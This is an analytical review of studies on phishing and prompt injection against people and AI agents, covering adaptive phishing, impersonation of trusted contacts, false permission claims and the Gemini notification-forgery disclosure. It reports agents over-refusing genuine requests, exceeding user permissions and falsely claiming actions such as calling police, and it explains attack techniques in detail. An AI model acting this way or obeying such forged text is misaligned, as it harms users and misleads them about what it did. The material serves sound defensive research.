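In all of these experiments, people saw the message for themselves. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead studied people who had handed a task to an AI agent and had not been told that an attack had compromised it. The researchers built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab and recruited 303 participants online. The nine scenarios included ranking job candidates, preparing a medical report and comparing taxi fares. Each participant completed three of them with an agent based on GPT-4o.

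In one scenario, participants asked a mail agent to review and reply to their emails. An attacker's email caused the agent to collect personal information from the other messages, send it to the attacker and delete the evidence. None of the scenarios tested whether people would obey a request that the agent had falsely attributed to a contact.

Li and colleagues also compared three levels of warning. Some participants saw a static notice at the start, and others saw a persistent reminder beside every answer from the agent. The rest got an interactive alert that interrupted the task whenever the agent's output was suspicious, and they had to acknowledge it before continuing. After each task, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable. They counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing the attack.

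| Warning | Participants | Attacks noticed, everyone | Technical professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static notice | 183 | 47 of 549 (8.6%) | 14 of 207 (6.8%) | 33 of 342 (9.6%) |
| Persistent reminder | 60 | 36 of 180 (20.0%) | 16 of 87 (18.4%) | 20 of 93 (21.5%) |
| Interactive alert | 60 | 45 of 180 (25.0%) | 14 of 63 (22.2%) | 31 of 117 (26.5%) |

Li and colleagues describe the percentages as shares of participants, but they must be shares of tasks. For the 69 technical professionals who saw the static notice, 6.8% isn't a whole number of people, but it matches 14 of their 207 tasks. The other percentages fit the same pattern, and the counts in the table are based on it. Counted by person, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed at least one attack.

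The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the groups. Its description of the method gives 101, 103 and 99 people, but its results tables give 183, 60 and 60. Only the sizes in the tables produce the reported overall rate of 14.1%; the other sizes would produce 17.8%. With 60 people in each group, the difference between the persistent reminder and the interactive alert could easily be due to chance. The finding that both did considerably better than the static notice is more reliable, although the paper doesn't explain why random assignment would put about three times as many people in one group as in each of the others.

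Few participants understood what had happened. They correctly described the attack in 2.7% of tasks with the static notice and 17.2% with the interactive alert. Li and colleagues present the 2.7% as a headline result for all users, but it applies only to those who saw the weakest warning. They also call it a rate of noticing at one point, which would contradict the 8.6% in their table.

These rates are low partly because there was little to notice. In one scenario, the only sign of the attack was an odd spelling in a cover letter. In another, the agent quoted an inflated fare for a rival taxi service, which few people would have reason to check. The experiment also had no group with an uncompromised agent, so nobody knows how often people would report something unusual when nothing was wrong.

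The results for the interactive alert are more worrying, because people reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of the tasks even though the alert had interrupted them over suspicious output from the agent. A system that could reliably recognise such output would do better to withhold it than to ask the user.

The alert helped most when people could check the output easily. For web searches, the share who noticed the attack rose from 9.8% with the static notice to 50% with the alert. For cover letters it rose from 6.3% to 40%, but for the mail agent only from 9.3% to 15%. Li and colleagues suggest that judging whether an email is authentic takes too much effort in the middle of a task. This is plausible, but only about 20 people can have used the mail agent with the alert, so 15% is about three people.

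Warnings also often led people who missed the attack to trust agents more afterwards. One participant said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". People seem to have taken the warning as a sign that someone had made the system safe.

### The expert's paradox

Technical professionals noticed fewer attacks than other participants at every level of warning. Li and colleagues call this the expert's paradox. They attribute it to experts using their knowledge to judge the agent's output while taking its honesty for granted. A programmer might check that a recommended software package would do the job without asking why the agent had recommended it. In the scenario where the agent suggested a malicious package, professionals noticed no problem in any task, while other participants noticed one in 8.1% of tasks.

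The evidence for the paradox is weak. Across all three levels of warning, professionals noticed 44 of 357 attacks (12.3%) and everyone else noticed 84 of 552 (15.2%). That 2.9-point gap has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, so it could well be chance. Professionals may also have had a different mix of tasks, because the researchers reserved one set of scenarios for people with relevant backgrounds. The finding that people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed fewer attacks than people with less education (4.6% against 10.7%) is better supported, but a degree isn't the same as technical expertise. The safest conclusion is that expertise didn't protect people. At Indiana, technology students had been the least vulnerable group, perhaps because technical knowledge helps people spot a wrong web address.

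It is also unclear whether trust in the agent caused people to miss attacks. People who reported little trust in the agent's output noticed 23% of attacks, compared with 7% for people who reported more. But they reported their trust after the task, so noticing a problem could have lowered it. Participants who felt sure beforehand that they could spot an AI's mistakes noticed about as many attacks as those who didn't.

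HAT-Lab is good evidence that people rarely catch a compromised agent while concentrating on their work. It's weaker evidence that the agent's involvement made them less careful, since no group did the same tasks without an agent. Participants also worked with invented inboxes, so they had no real colleagues to trust.

### How AI summaries shift opinions

Research on search engines does compare people who see AI output with people who don't. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. For most participants, the page included an AI summary that emphasised either the benefits or the harms. The summary appeared above or below the results and contained only information already in them.

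People's attitudes moved about 0.4 points towards the summary's position on a six-point scale, whichever side it took. This is a small effect, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries of the harms also influenced what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but summaries of the benefits had no clear effect on either. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes slightly more than one in the middle. In several comparisons, summaries had more influence on people who generally trusted AI.

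The effect can't have come from new facts, because the summary had none. It might have come from trust in the AI, or a short, one-sided text may just be easier to absorb than twelve mixed search results. Xu and colleagues didn't show anyone the same summary under a human author's name, so their experiment can't separate these explanations. The summaries also had no sender and contained no request, so a small change in someone's opinion of raw milk is only weak evidence about whether Marta would send confidential accounts.

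### An experiment on the sender and the assistant together

No experiment yet seems to vary both who supposedly sent a message and whether an assistant relays it. The Indiana researchers varied the sender, Xu and colleagues varied the presence of an AI summary, and Li and colleagues varied the warnings. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes an experiment in which one group saw an AI agent's verdict on each email before deciding whether it was malicious. But an agent that judges an email has a different role from an assistant that reports what Helen wants.

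The missing experiment would need at least four groups. Each participant would receive a request under either a colleague's name or a stranger's, and would either read the notification on a screen or hear an assistant report it. The important result is how much the assistant changes the value of the colleague's name:

*change = (colleague relayed − stranger relayed) − (colleague on screen − stranger on screen)*

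Each term is the percentage of people who comply. Some invented numbers show why this matters.

| How the request arrives | Colleague's name | Stranger's name | Value of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the screen | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Relayed, if the assistant strengthens the name | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Relayed, if the assistant makes any sender credible | 70% | 55% | 15 points |

If the assistant increases people's trust in a contact's name, false attributions are especially dangerous, and identifying the sender correctly should prevent much of the harm. If it makes any sender credible, correct attribution would help less, because people would comply with many strangers too.

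The experiment would have to be large. With compliance near 50% and *n* people in each group, the standard error of the change is about 1/√*n*. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 10 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 780 people per group, or more than 3,100 in total. For a change of 20 points, they would need about 200 per group.

Hearing a message from an assistant also differs from reading it because the listener gets an AI's version and can't see the screen. To separate these effects, two more groups could hear an ordinary text-to-speech program read the notification word for word. If they complied as often as the people who heard the assistant, the missing screen would be a likelier explanation than trust in the AI.

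The colleague should be real, because participants would not have built up years of trust in an invented one such as Helen. Researchers could recruit pairs of colleagues. One would let the researchers use their name, a permission the 810 supposed senders at Indiana were never asked to give. The other would agree to test an assistant while driving in a simulator, knowing that the study might involve deception but not what kind. The requests could be for a harmless file created for the study.

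Some requests should be genuine, because a safeguard that makes people ignore real colleagues also causes problems. The researchers should also record whether participants open the conversation or phone the colleague before sending anything, since a person who believes a false report at first but checks it in time hasn't come to any harm.

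## Experiments on AI agents: which senders and requests they obey

An agent that can upload files for Marta gives the thief a more direct route to the client accounts. If the agent mistakes the thief's message for a real request from Helen, it can send the accounts before Marta knows about it. Agents are also much easier to study than people, because researchers can put one in a simulated inbox and test hundreds of messages, changing one sentence at a time, without deceiving anyone.

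### Phishing emails adapted to the agent

In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) asked agents to manage an inbox. For each email, the agent saw the sender, subject, text and links, and chose an action such as reporting the email, archiving it, replying or clicking a link. They counted a phishing email as detected if the agent reported, archived or ignored it, or unsubscribed. They counted the agent as complying if it clicked a link, provided information or drafted an unsafe reply. A harmless reply to a phishing email therefore counted as neither detection nor compliance.

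The first test used phishing emails from public collections, most of which date from the 2000s. All six agents identified every email as phishing and complied with none. The models may have seen some of these old, widely available emails in training, which makes the result less reassuring.

Next, one language model wrote new phishing emails from written guidelines, and another revised the guidelines. After each revision, the researchers tried the new emails on the agent and kept the change only if the agent did worse. They ran up to 25 rounds for each agent. The emails could not explicitly command the agent to override its instructions, so they had to persuade it much as they would persuade a person.

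| Agent | Detected before adaptation | Detected after | Complied before | Complied after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 92% | 0% | 8% | 83% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 75% | 17% | 8% | 58% |
| Grok-4.20 | 83% | 17% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 45% | 0% | 9% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from only 11 or 12 phishing emails, so Qwen's 83% means 10 emails out of 12. The rates after adaptation are probably too high, because they exactly match the results of each agent's best round, and the best result from 25 rounds is partly luck. In a larger set of 180 evaluations using the adapted guidelines, the agents complied 12% of the time and missed 28% of the emails, compared with averages of 29% and 54% in the table. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but choosing the best round would produce one.

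Gemini's perfect record overstates its resistance. The rounds aimed at Gemini produced no successful attack, but it complied with 2 of 11 emails written from the guidelines adapted to Qwen. Only Claude Sonnet 5 detected every email in all six adapted batches.

Tan and colleagues also combined what they had learned into one set of guidelines and tested it on nine other agents. Four of them, including GPT-5 mini and Qwen-Max, detected fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%. The other five, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, detected more than 90%.

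The models achieved some of that success by reporting too many emails. GPT-5.6 also reported five of the nine harmless workplace emails in its batch, and Opus 4.8 reported four. An agent like that would protect the client accounts, but it would also treat some of Helen's real messages as attacks.

An agent's system prompt, the standing instructions its developer gives it, can matter as much as the choice of model. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, ran 220,000 tests with 11 models and 10 system prompts. GPT-4o-mini let through under 1% of phishing emails with a prompt that stressed security and 97% with one that stressed efficiency.

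Some of the most successful prompts told the agent to check whether the sender's web domain matched the domain of the links. The best of them caught 93.7% of phishing emails and wrongly blocked 3.8% of legitimate ones. But when the attacker controlled both domains and made them match, the detection rates of these prompts fell by up to half. Litvak examined the models' explanations for letting such emails through and found that 98% of the explanations were consistent with the mistaken assumption that matching domains meant an honest sender.

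The agents had followed their instructions correctly. The instructions worked on the original emails because 98.4% of the legitimate ones had matching domains, but they failed once attackers could also send emails with matching domains. Similarly, Helen's name on a message is weaker evidence that she sent it when attackers can forge messages from her.

### Continuing work, authority and urgency

To find out what made the adapted emails effective, Tan and colleagues had a language model mark the 180 emails for six of Cialdini's principles of persuasion. They then calculated a phi coefficient for each principle, which measures how strongly two yes-or-no facts go together:

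*φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))*

Here agents missed *a* and caught *b* of the emails that used the principle, and missed *c* and caught *d* of the other emails. Phi is 0 if agents miss the same share of both groups, and 1 if they miss every email that uses the principle and no others. If 90 of the 180 emails used the principle, and agents missed 35 of those and 16 of the rest, phi would be 0.23.

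Appeals to commitment had the strongest link with missed emails (0.24). These emails presented the request as a continuation of shared work or of something the recipient had already agreed to do. A friendly tone was also linked with missed emails (0.19), but not with compliance. Emails that used authority or urgency were easier to detect (−0.15 and −0.20).

The evidence that commitment framing helps an email go undetected is much stronger than the evidence that it makes agents comply. A rough test of whether a link could be chance is to multiply phi squared by the number of emails and compare the result with the usual threshold of 3.8. Commitment scores 10.4 for missed emails but 3.5 for compliance, and the agents complied only 21 times.

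Neither figure shows that the framing caused the failures. The 180 evaluations pool results from six agents, each of which received emails adapted to it. If the emails for Qwen mentioned earlier commitments more often than those for Claude, these mentions would correlate with failure in the pooled data even if they had no effect on either agent.

An ablation, in which researchers remove one part to see what changes, gives better evidence about cause. Tan and colleagues removed the commitment framing from their combined guidelines, then replaced it with authority and urgency. Their reported percentages imply that each test used 12 phishing emails.

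| Guidelines | Gemini-3.5-Flash detected | GPT-5.4 detected | Gemini complied | GPT-5.4 complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Commitment removed | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Authority and urgency instead | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 0 | 0 |

Across both agents, removing commitment raised detection from 11 of the 24 emails to 18, an increase that could still be due to chance. Replacing commitment with authority and urgency raised detection from 11 to all 24, which is almost certainly not due to chance. Pressure therefore seems a poor way to deceive these two agents, perhaps because the models have learned to recognise it from ordinary phishing, which so often relies on it.

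Marta would know whether she had made such a promise, but the agents in this experiment couldn't check. Each email arrived by itself, with no address book or earlier messages to check it against, so a project the attacker made up looked as real as any other.

*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026), by Bryan Boots of the University of Missouri–Kansas City, tested a reminder of a real agreement. AI agents worked together on short briefings. One agent agreed to prepare a briefing and have it checked. A dishonest agent then proposed releasing it outside the organisation, which the user hadn't approved.

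The agent that received the proposal asked to release the briefing in 26 of 60 exchanges (43.3%), and in 58 of 60 (96.7%) when the proposal also cited the earlier agreement. In 32 matched pairs of exchanges, the agent asked to release the briefing only when the proposal cited the agreement, and no pair showed the opposite change. Software outside the model blocked every unauthorised release, so these figures are for attempted releases.

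The difference is too large to be chance, but its cause is less clear. The version without the reminder had, in its place, a sentence asking the agent to judge the proposal on its merits, which may have made the agent more careful. In another comparison, with no earlier exchange, the agent asked for release all 60 times, so it was willing to release the briefing even without an agreement. Something about the exchange without the reminder seems to have restrained the agent, and citing the agreement removed most of that restraint.

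Boots used one small model, Qwen3-4B, for every agent, and larger models may behave differently. The experiment also tested claims of authority, but the agent's behaviour was too uniform to reveal any effect. With or without such a claim, the agent never marked an unsupported fact as verified and always asked for the unauthorised release.

These failures happened even though every agent in the exchanges had a verified identity. In a separate set of 80 attacks, showing the receiving agent where each claim had come from raised the rate of unauthorised requests from 47.5% to 76.3%, for reasons that remain unclear. Giving the agent trusted results from evidence checks and instructions to compare the request with what the user had approved brought the rate down to 15%.

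### Posing as someone the user trusts

An attacker posing as a relative can keep talking to the target, whereas a phishing email is usually a single attempt. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) tested agents in long conversations of this kind. GPT-5.4 played an attacker who messaged the agent as someone the user trusted, such as the user's mother, and tried to get money or login details. In simulated apps, the agent could make payments, look up passwords, search the web and contact people in the user's address book.

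The researchers wrote 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, with advice from anti-fraud specialists. The tasks cover eight areas of life, including work, shopping and travel, at four levels of difficulty.

| Level | What the attacker knows about the user | What happens if the agent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost nothing | Relatives answer and deny the story |
| 2 | Basic facts, such as relatives' names | Relatives answer and deny the story |
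| 3 | Detailed records, such as recent payments and medical results | Nobody answers, and searches find nothing |
| 4 | Detailed records | Accomplices answer and confirm the story |

On the Chinese tasks, attacks succeeded against GPT-6 16.9% of the time and against Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 84.3% of the time. The average for the 11 models was 53.9%. GPT-5.4 had the second-lowest rate, 18.1%, which amounts to two more successful attacks than GPT-6, too small a difference to show which model is more resistant.

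On the English tasks, where GPT-6 wasn't tested, the attack success rate ranged from 38.8% against Gemini 3.1 to 94.4% against Seed-2.0. The rate against GPT-5.4 was 43.1%, much higher than in Chinese, while the rate against Gemini 3.1 was lower than in Chinese. The two sets differ in their stories and customs as well as their language, so any of these could explain the changes.

The attacks' success rate rose sharply at level 3. He and colleagues take this as confirmation that being able to verify a story is the main defence. But level 3 also gives the attacker far more information, and the attacks at levels 3 and 4 have five to eight steps, compared with one to three at the lower levels, so the agent has more opportunities to make a mistake. Any of these changes could have caused the rise.

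Even at level 1, where the attacker knew almost nothing about the user, 72.5% of the Chinese attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded. The success rate rose to 94.9% at level 4.

He and colleagues don't report how success varied with the identity the attacker assumed, but their results by area of life give a rough idea. In Chinese, family-related areas were the most vulnerable. Attacks in the social area succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 57.1% in payments and 31.7% at work. In English, the rate at work was 65.0%. A false relative may therefore deceive an agent more often than a false manager in one setting but not another. The areas also differ in what the attacker asks for, so identity alone may not explain the gaps.

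Agents rarely checked what they were told. On the Chinese tasks, their standing instructions were to confirm suspicious requests through an independent channel, but the models verified on average only about 14.5% of the claims they could have checked, and none verified as many as 32%.

Checking more often didn't always help. DeepSeek-v4 verified the most claims (31.6%), but attacks on it succeeded 75% of the time. In one level 4 conversation, it tried all five channels available for checking the story. Accomplices had taken over those channels and confirmed that the user's father was in hospital, and the agent paid out $6,550 in six transfers. Checking through a second channel protects the user only if the attacker doesn't control that channel too.

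GPT-5.4 resisted most of the Chinese-language attacks, largely by refusing requests, though it verified only 9.5% of claims. The researchers also gave the agents 40 genuine requests in Chinese from real contacts. GPT-5.4 refused 45% of these and completed 27.5%. Most of the other models completed nearly all of them, but usually without checking them first.

Training can improve this balance. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in simulated conversations with an attacker, rewarding it for checking claims and resisting the attack. Attack success on the Chinese tasks fell from 84.3% to 38.8%. The trained model still completed 87.5% of the genuine requests, and 77.5% after checking first. But GPT-5.4 played the attacker in both training and testing, so the model may have learned to resist GPT-5.4's tactics in particular.

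### Safety instructions, with and without injection

A developer can also add stricter rules to an agent's system prompt. He et al. added five, including one that required the agent to verify the requester's identity before any transfer. They tested the rules on GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, first against ordinary deception and then against an attacker who also inserted commands for the agent into the conversation.

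| Model and language | Deception only, usual prompt | Deception only, extra rules | With injection, usual prompt | With injection, extra rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Chinese | 18.1% | 0.6% | 68.8% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4, English | 43.1% | 16.3% | 72.5% | 70.6% |
| GLM-5, Chinese | 61.8% | 36.9% | 56.2% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5, English | 53.7% | 35.0% | 23.8% | 21.3% |

The rules greatly reduced the success of ordinary deception in every row. They made a large difference against injection only for GPT-5.4 in Chinese. A developer who tested the rules only on deception could conclude that GPT-5.4 was almost immune, although nearly half of the combined attacks would still succeed.

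Injection can help or hurt the attacker. It raised the success rate against GPT-6 from 16.9% to 42.5% on the Chinese tasks, but lowered it against Claude Opus 4.6 from 35.0% to 15.6%. He and colleagues suggest that Opus detected the inserted commands and then treated the whole conversation as more suspect. If so, adding an injection to a believable story is risky for the attacker, because a model that detects the injection may also reject the story.

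The models also differed in how they handled genuine requests under the rules. In Chinese, GLM-5 completed 90% of them, nearly always after checking. GPT-5.4 refused 55%, more than before.

The agents also often said they had done things they hadn't, such as calling the police. With the extra rules, GLM-5 made 221 such claims across the 160 Chinese tasks, up from 187, while GPT-5.4's total fell from 64 to 52. A false claim could do harm even when the agent sends no money. If Marta's agent told her it had phoned Helen, she would have little reason to phone Helen herself.

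### False claims of permission

An agent has to judge both who is asking for an action and whether its user has permitted it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who drew on contextual integrity to analyze agents' decisions, tested this with 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause. One version claimed that the recipient's assistant already had permission to reply, for instance under a company policy. The other made no such claim, and might say only that an automated reply would be fine.

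The researchers first tested two filters from Meta that scan text for prompt injections. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 on AUROC, a common measure of the probability that a filter gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. Guessing would score 0.5. These results are unsurprising because the filters are designed to detect suspicious commands, and these emails contained none. No filter that reads only the email could determine what the recipient had permitted.

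Next, the researchers gave the emails to Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, in an agent that could send replies. When the user had asked only for a summary, the agent still replied to 49.8% of the neutral emails and 54.0% of those that claimed permission, so the false claim added only about four percentage points. Most of the mistakes came from the agent's tendency to answer emails that invited a reply.

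A version of Llama trained to resist prompt injections did worse, replying to 85.1% and 88.2%. It also flagged fewer suspicious emails when asked to. On a separate set of 4,300 injections written by people, neither model sent anything, but the original flagged 89.8% and the trained version 54.6%. Training against one kind of attack seems to have made the model worse at judging, or at least reporting, what was wrong with an email.

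Newer models resisted the simple claims of permission much better, until an attacker could revise the emails. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian chose 150 of the scenarios and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both the agent and the attacker. The original emails succeeded in one scenario (0.67%). The attacker then rewrote the emails using feedback on each failure. Its first attempt worked 61.4% of the time, and it eventually succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios.

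The winning emails most often included an invented earlier message from the user. Claude pointed out that its user had given no such instruction when an email merely said that a manager had approved the reply, but it treated the same permission as an instruction when it appeared in what looked like the user's own words. Marta's name would be more useful to such an attacker than Helen's, because Marta decides what her agent may do.

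This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models identify a speaker largely by how the text sounds. It also means an agent can correctly identify who sent an email but be wrong about who wrote part of it. The email service can verify the account that sent the message, but not an older message that the sender claims to be quoting.

The 96.7% figure reflects a persistent, well-informed attacker and is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary attack would work. The attacker could read the agent's standing instructions and had up to 45 attempts at each scenario. The agent's instructions also told it to send appropriate replies without asking the user first, which removed an obvious safeguard. The researchers counted any unauthorised email as a success, even a short note confirming attendance at a training course, and an agent might be more careful with client accounts.

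The successful emails also worked on other models without further changes, in 63.3% of cases against GPT-5.4, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker could therefore refine emails on one model and then use them against another.

Even an honest message can lead an agent to exceed its permissions. In another experiment, a colleague's email made two requests, one that the user had permitted and one that would send information outside the organisation without approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the unapproved email 6% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. When the user had explicitly said that outside emails needed approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the others. Marta's standing instruction to send Helen whatever she needs would be safer if Marta also specified what Helen may not have.

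### Does familiarity itself persuade an agent?

At Indiana University, students were far more likely to enter their passwords when an email carried a friend's name than a stranger's. None of these experiments on agents makes the same comparison. The senders in *AgentPhishing* were all invented, and the agents had never dealt with any of them. The attackers in *SEA* posed as people the user trusted, but no stranger made the same requests, so the results don't show how many attacks would have succeeded without the false identity.

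The closest test of familiarity had the opposite result. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios in which a user let an agent handle certain requests from a particular colleague. The colleague then asked for something beyond that permission, straight away or after 1 to 10 ordinary requests. The table gives the share of these unauthorized requests that each agent carried out.

| Agent | No earlier requests | After earlier requests |
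|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The agents became more careful with a colleague they had dealt with before, but still carried out more than 90% of the requests the user had permitted. The most likely explanation is that the earlier requests served as examples of what the permission covered, which made an unusual request stand out.

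If Helen regularly asks for client accounts, a thief who hijacks her account could probably get them too, but the same history might make the agent refuse a request for Marta's password. The thief could try to change the pattern gradually, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn about but didn't test. The conversations in *SEA* suggest that this could work, since attackers often began with a small payment and moved on to larger ones, and agents tended to judge each request separately instead of noticing the total.

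On current evidence, a believable context persuades agents, and a familiar name has no proven additional effect. The name still matters when a user has attached permissions to it, as Marta has done with Helen's name.

To measure the effect of a sender's name separately, researchers could give an agent an inbox with months of real conversation and send it the same request from a saved contact and from an unknown person. They would need to test the contact both with and without a standing permission. If the contact's name mattered only with a permission, developers could concentrate on verifying senders and limiting what each one may request. A difference without any permission would mean that agents also trust familiar people more, as the students did.

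The results so far also suggest that a blind forger has one advantage against agents that they lack against people. People often dismissed AI-written phishing emails because a detail about their job was wrong. An agent that sees each message on its own has nothing to check such details against, so a forger could invent a shared project and lose little by guessing wrong. Letting the agent search Marta's earlier messages would remove some of that advantage, if it searches before it acts.

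## Demonstrations on real products: forged messages from contacts

Most of the experiments on agents took place in simulated inboxes, where researchers controlled everything the agent could see. A thief who wants to give Marta a false request from Helen has to get it past any protections in a finished product. Security researchers have done this with Google's Gemini, and they have used similar methods to make Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT pass on false warnings.

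### Calendar invitations, the earlier route into Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) sent calendar invitations, emails and shared documents that contained instructions for Gemini. The instructions had no effect until the user asked an ordinary question, such as what meetings were coming up. Gemini then read the attacker's invitation along with the rest of the calendar, and its text changed what Gemini did next.

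The team recorded 14 attacks on Gemini's web app, its mobile app and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. Some changed only what Gemini told the user, for instance by adding spam or a phishing link. Others used Gemini's connections to other services to delete calendar events, leak emails or open the windows of a flat. The researchers attacked only their own accounts, which kept the tests safe but meant no unsuspecting person had to decide whether to believe Gemini.

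Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risks, using a method adapted from a car industry standard. The rating combines how much harm an attack would do with how likely it is. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, which cover the equipment and expertise the attacker needs, how often an opportunity arises, what the attacker has to know, how long preparation takes and how much the user has to do.

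None of the six factors measures the share of attempts that succeed. An attack that needs extensive help from the victim would score 0 for the user's part, but it could score 3 on everything else and still average 2.5, which counts as "very likely". The score is better understood as a measure of how easy an attack is to attempt. The harm score has a similar gap for false messages. Showing the user disinformation counts as minor harm and a loss of more than $10,000 as critical, so the rating of a forged payment request depends on whether the user believes it.

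The team reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025 and agreed to wait 90 days before publishing. In a statement dated 26 June, Google said it had added more confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and content classifiers, which are programs that examine text for signs of an injection. Google thanked the researchers but described the techniques as "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on its products.

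### What a stranger's notification could make Gemini say

Or Yair of SafeBreach, one of the three researchers, tested the new defences by sending text messages instead of calendar invitations. Google received the results on 17 August 2025, less than two months after its statement.

When a user asked Gemini's voice assistant on Android to read their notifications, text in a stranger's message could change what the assistant said. In the simplest attack, Gemini reported an error that hadn't happened and told the user to click to refresh.

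A more elaborate version used the name of the victim's manager, played in the example by Yair. Gemini told the victim that it had found one WhatsApp message from the manager, asking for some research documents to be uploaded to a Google Drive folder. The manager had sent nothing. The announcement gave the number of messages, the app, the sender and the request, just as a genuine one would, so a listener had no obvious reason to doubt it.

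The notification can come from any account, but this version still requires the attacker to find out who the manager is.

Blind forgery removes that need. Gemini had already loaded the user's other notifications by the time the injected text took effect, and it attributed the false message to the first real sender it found among them. SafeBreach concludes that attackers could target millions of people this way.

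The method has some limits that SafeBreach doesn't discuss. It works only if at least one real message is waiting, because otherwise the attacker has no name to use. The first sender might also be a poor match for the request. An attacker could choose a request that would suit almost any sender, such as asking the user to open a link to a photo, but might then gain less from each person who complied.

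Yair also fooled the check meant to confirm that a user has agreed to an action, and so got Gemini to open a window, start a video call and save a false fact to its long-term memory.

### Why messages are more useful to a forger than invitations

SafeBreach argues that calendar events allow only limited manipulation, whereas a message can present a convincing request from someone the user trusts. This is partly because Marta expects times and places when she asks Gemini about her meetings, so a sudden request for client accounts would sound out of place. A request from Helen would seem normal if Marta had asked who had written to her.

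Messages are also easier to deliver. The calendar attacks required the victim's email address, but a notification can come from any app that lets a stranger write to the user. Yair lists SMS, WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram and Messenger, and calls the number of routes "effectively infinite". That exaggerates slightly, since some of these services let users restrict messages from strangers, but an attacker needs only one working route.

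Invitations last longer than notifications, which helps an attacker. A meeting stays in the calendar until its date, so Gemini may read it whenever the user asks about that week. A notification disappears once the user opens or dismisses it, which many people will do long before they ask an assistant to read it.

### Google's fix

Google treated the report as a high priority and confirmed on 14 November 2025 that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated the attacks. SafeBreach published the research on 3 June 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*, SafeBreach wanted to raise awareness of prompt injection and encourage stronger defences.

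According to The Hacker News, Google made the change on its own servers, so users had no update to install. The site adds that SafeBreach lists no CVE, the identifier for a flaw in a public vulnerability catalogue, and that there is no evidence that anyone has used the technique in a real attack. Anyone still worried can disconnect Utilities from Gemini or withdraw the Google app's permission to read notifications, but then Gemini can't read out genuine messages either.

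The published attacks should therefore no longer work as they did. It's less clear how well the classifier would handle new ones, because SafeBreach doesn't report what share of forged notifications the classifier catches or how many genuine ones it blocks by mistake. Google had also listed content classifiers among its defences in June 2025, two months before Yair reported a way around them.

To catch a blind forgery, a classifier can look for instructions about how an assistant should report the message. A blind forgery needs them to make Gemini attach another person's name to the text, and messages between friends rarely contain them. A forgery that only adds false data, like the attacks that Choi and colleagues studied, would be harder to catch.

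Google's earlier defences suggest that Yair's advice to consider users' trust in people outside the AI system is easy to overlook. Confirmations and link checks protect against harmful actions and links, but a forged request from Helen may need neither an action by Gemini nor a link. Gemini only speaks a sentence, and Marta uploads the client accounts herself. A company that ranks injections by what the assistant can do might treat this one as minor, although Marta can do far more with the accounts than Gemini can.

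### How many people could a forger deceive?

SafeBreach's claim about millions of targets concerns how many people an attacker could write to. The number who would be deceived is smaller, and a simple formula separates the steps in between:

*expected victims = messages sent × share read by an assistant × chance the forgery works × chance the user complies*

Each of the last three terms applies only to messages that passed the previous step. The chance of compliance, for example, is the chance that someone who hears the forged message does what it asks.

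Suppose an attacker sends a million blind forgeries and assistants read 2% of them, or 20,000, aloud. If the forgery works on 30% of those, 6,000 people hear a false message that seems to come from someone they know. If one in ten complies, the attack has 600 victims.

In ordinary spear phishing, the attacker researches each target and writes under the name of a suitable contact. No assistant is involved, so the second term becomes the share of messages the target reads, and the third the chance that the false name looks right on screen. The numbers in this comparison are illustrative.

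| | Blind forgery | Ordinary spear phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Share read | 2%, by an assistant | 80%, by the target |
| Chance the false name works | 30% | 90% |
| Chance the person complies | 10% | 25% |
| Expected victims | 600 | 180 |
| Victims per 1,000 messages | 0.6 | 180 |

The blind forger deceives more people in total, but each researched message is worth 300 blind ones. If sending a message costs one cent, spear phishing pays better as long as researching a target costs less than about $3.

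Researching a target's contacts may well take little effort, since the Indiana researchers could already automate it in 2005 and language models can now write the tailored messages. Blind forgery therefore seems most useful against people whose friends and colleagues aren't listed publicly. The attacker also doesn't have to guess which contacts still write to the target, because the borrowed name comes from a message that has just arrived.

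The 10% chance of compliance is an average over whoever is first in the queue.

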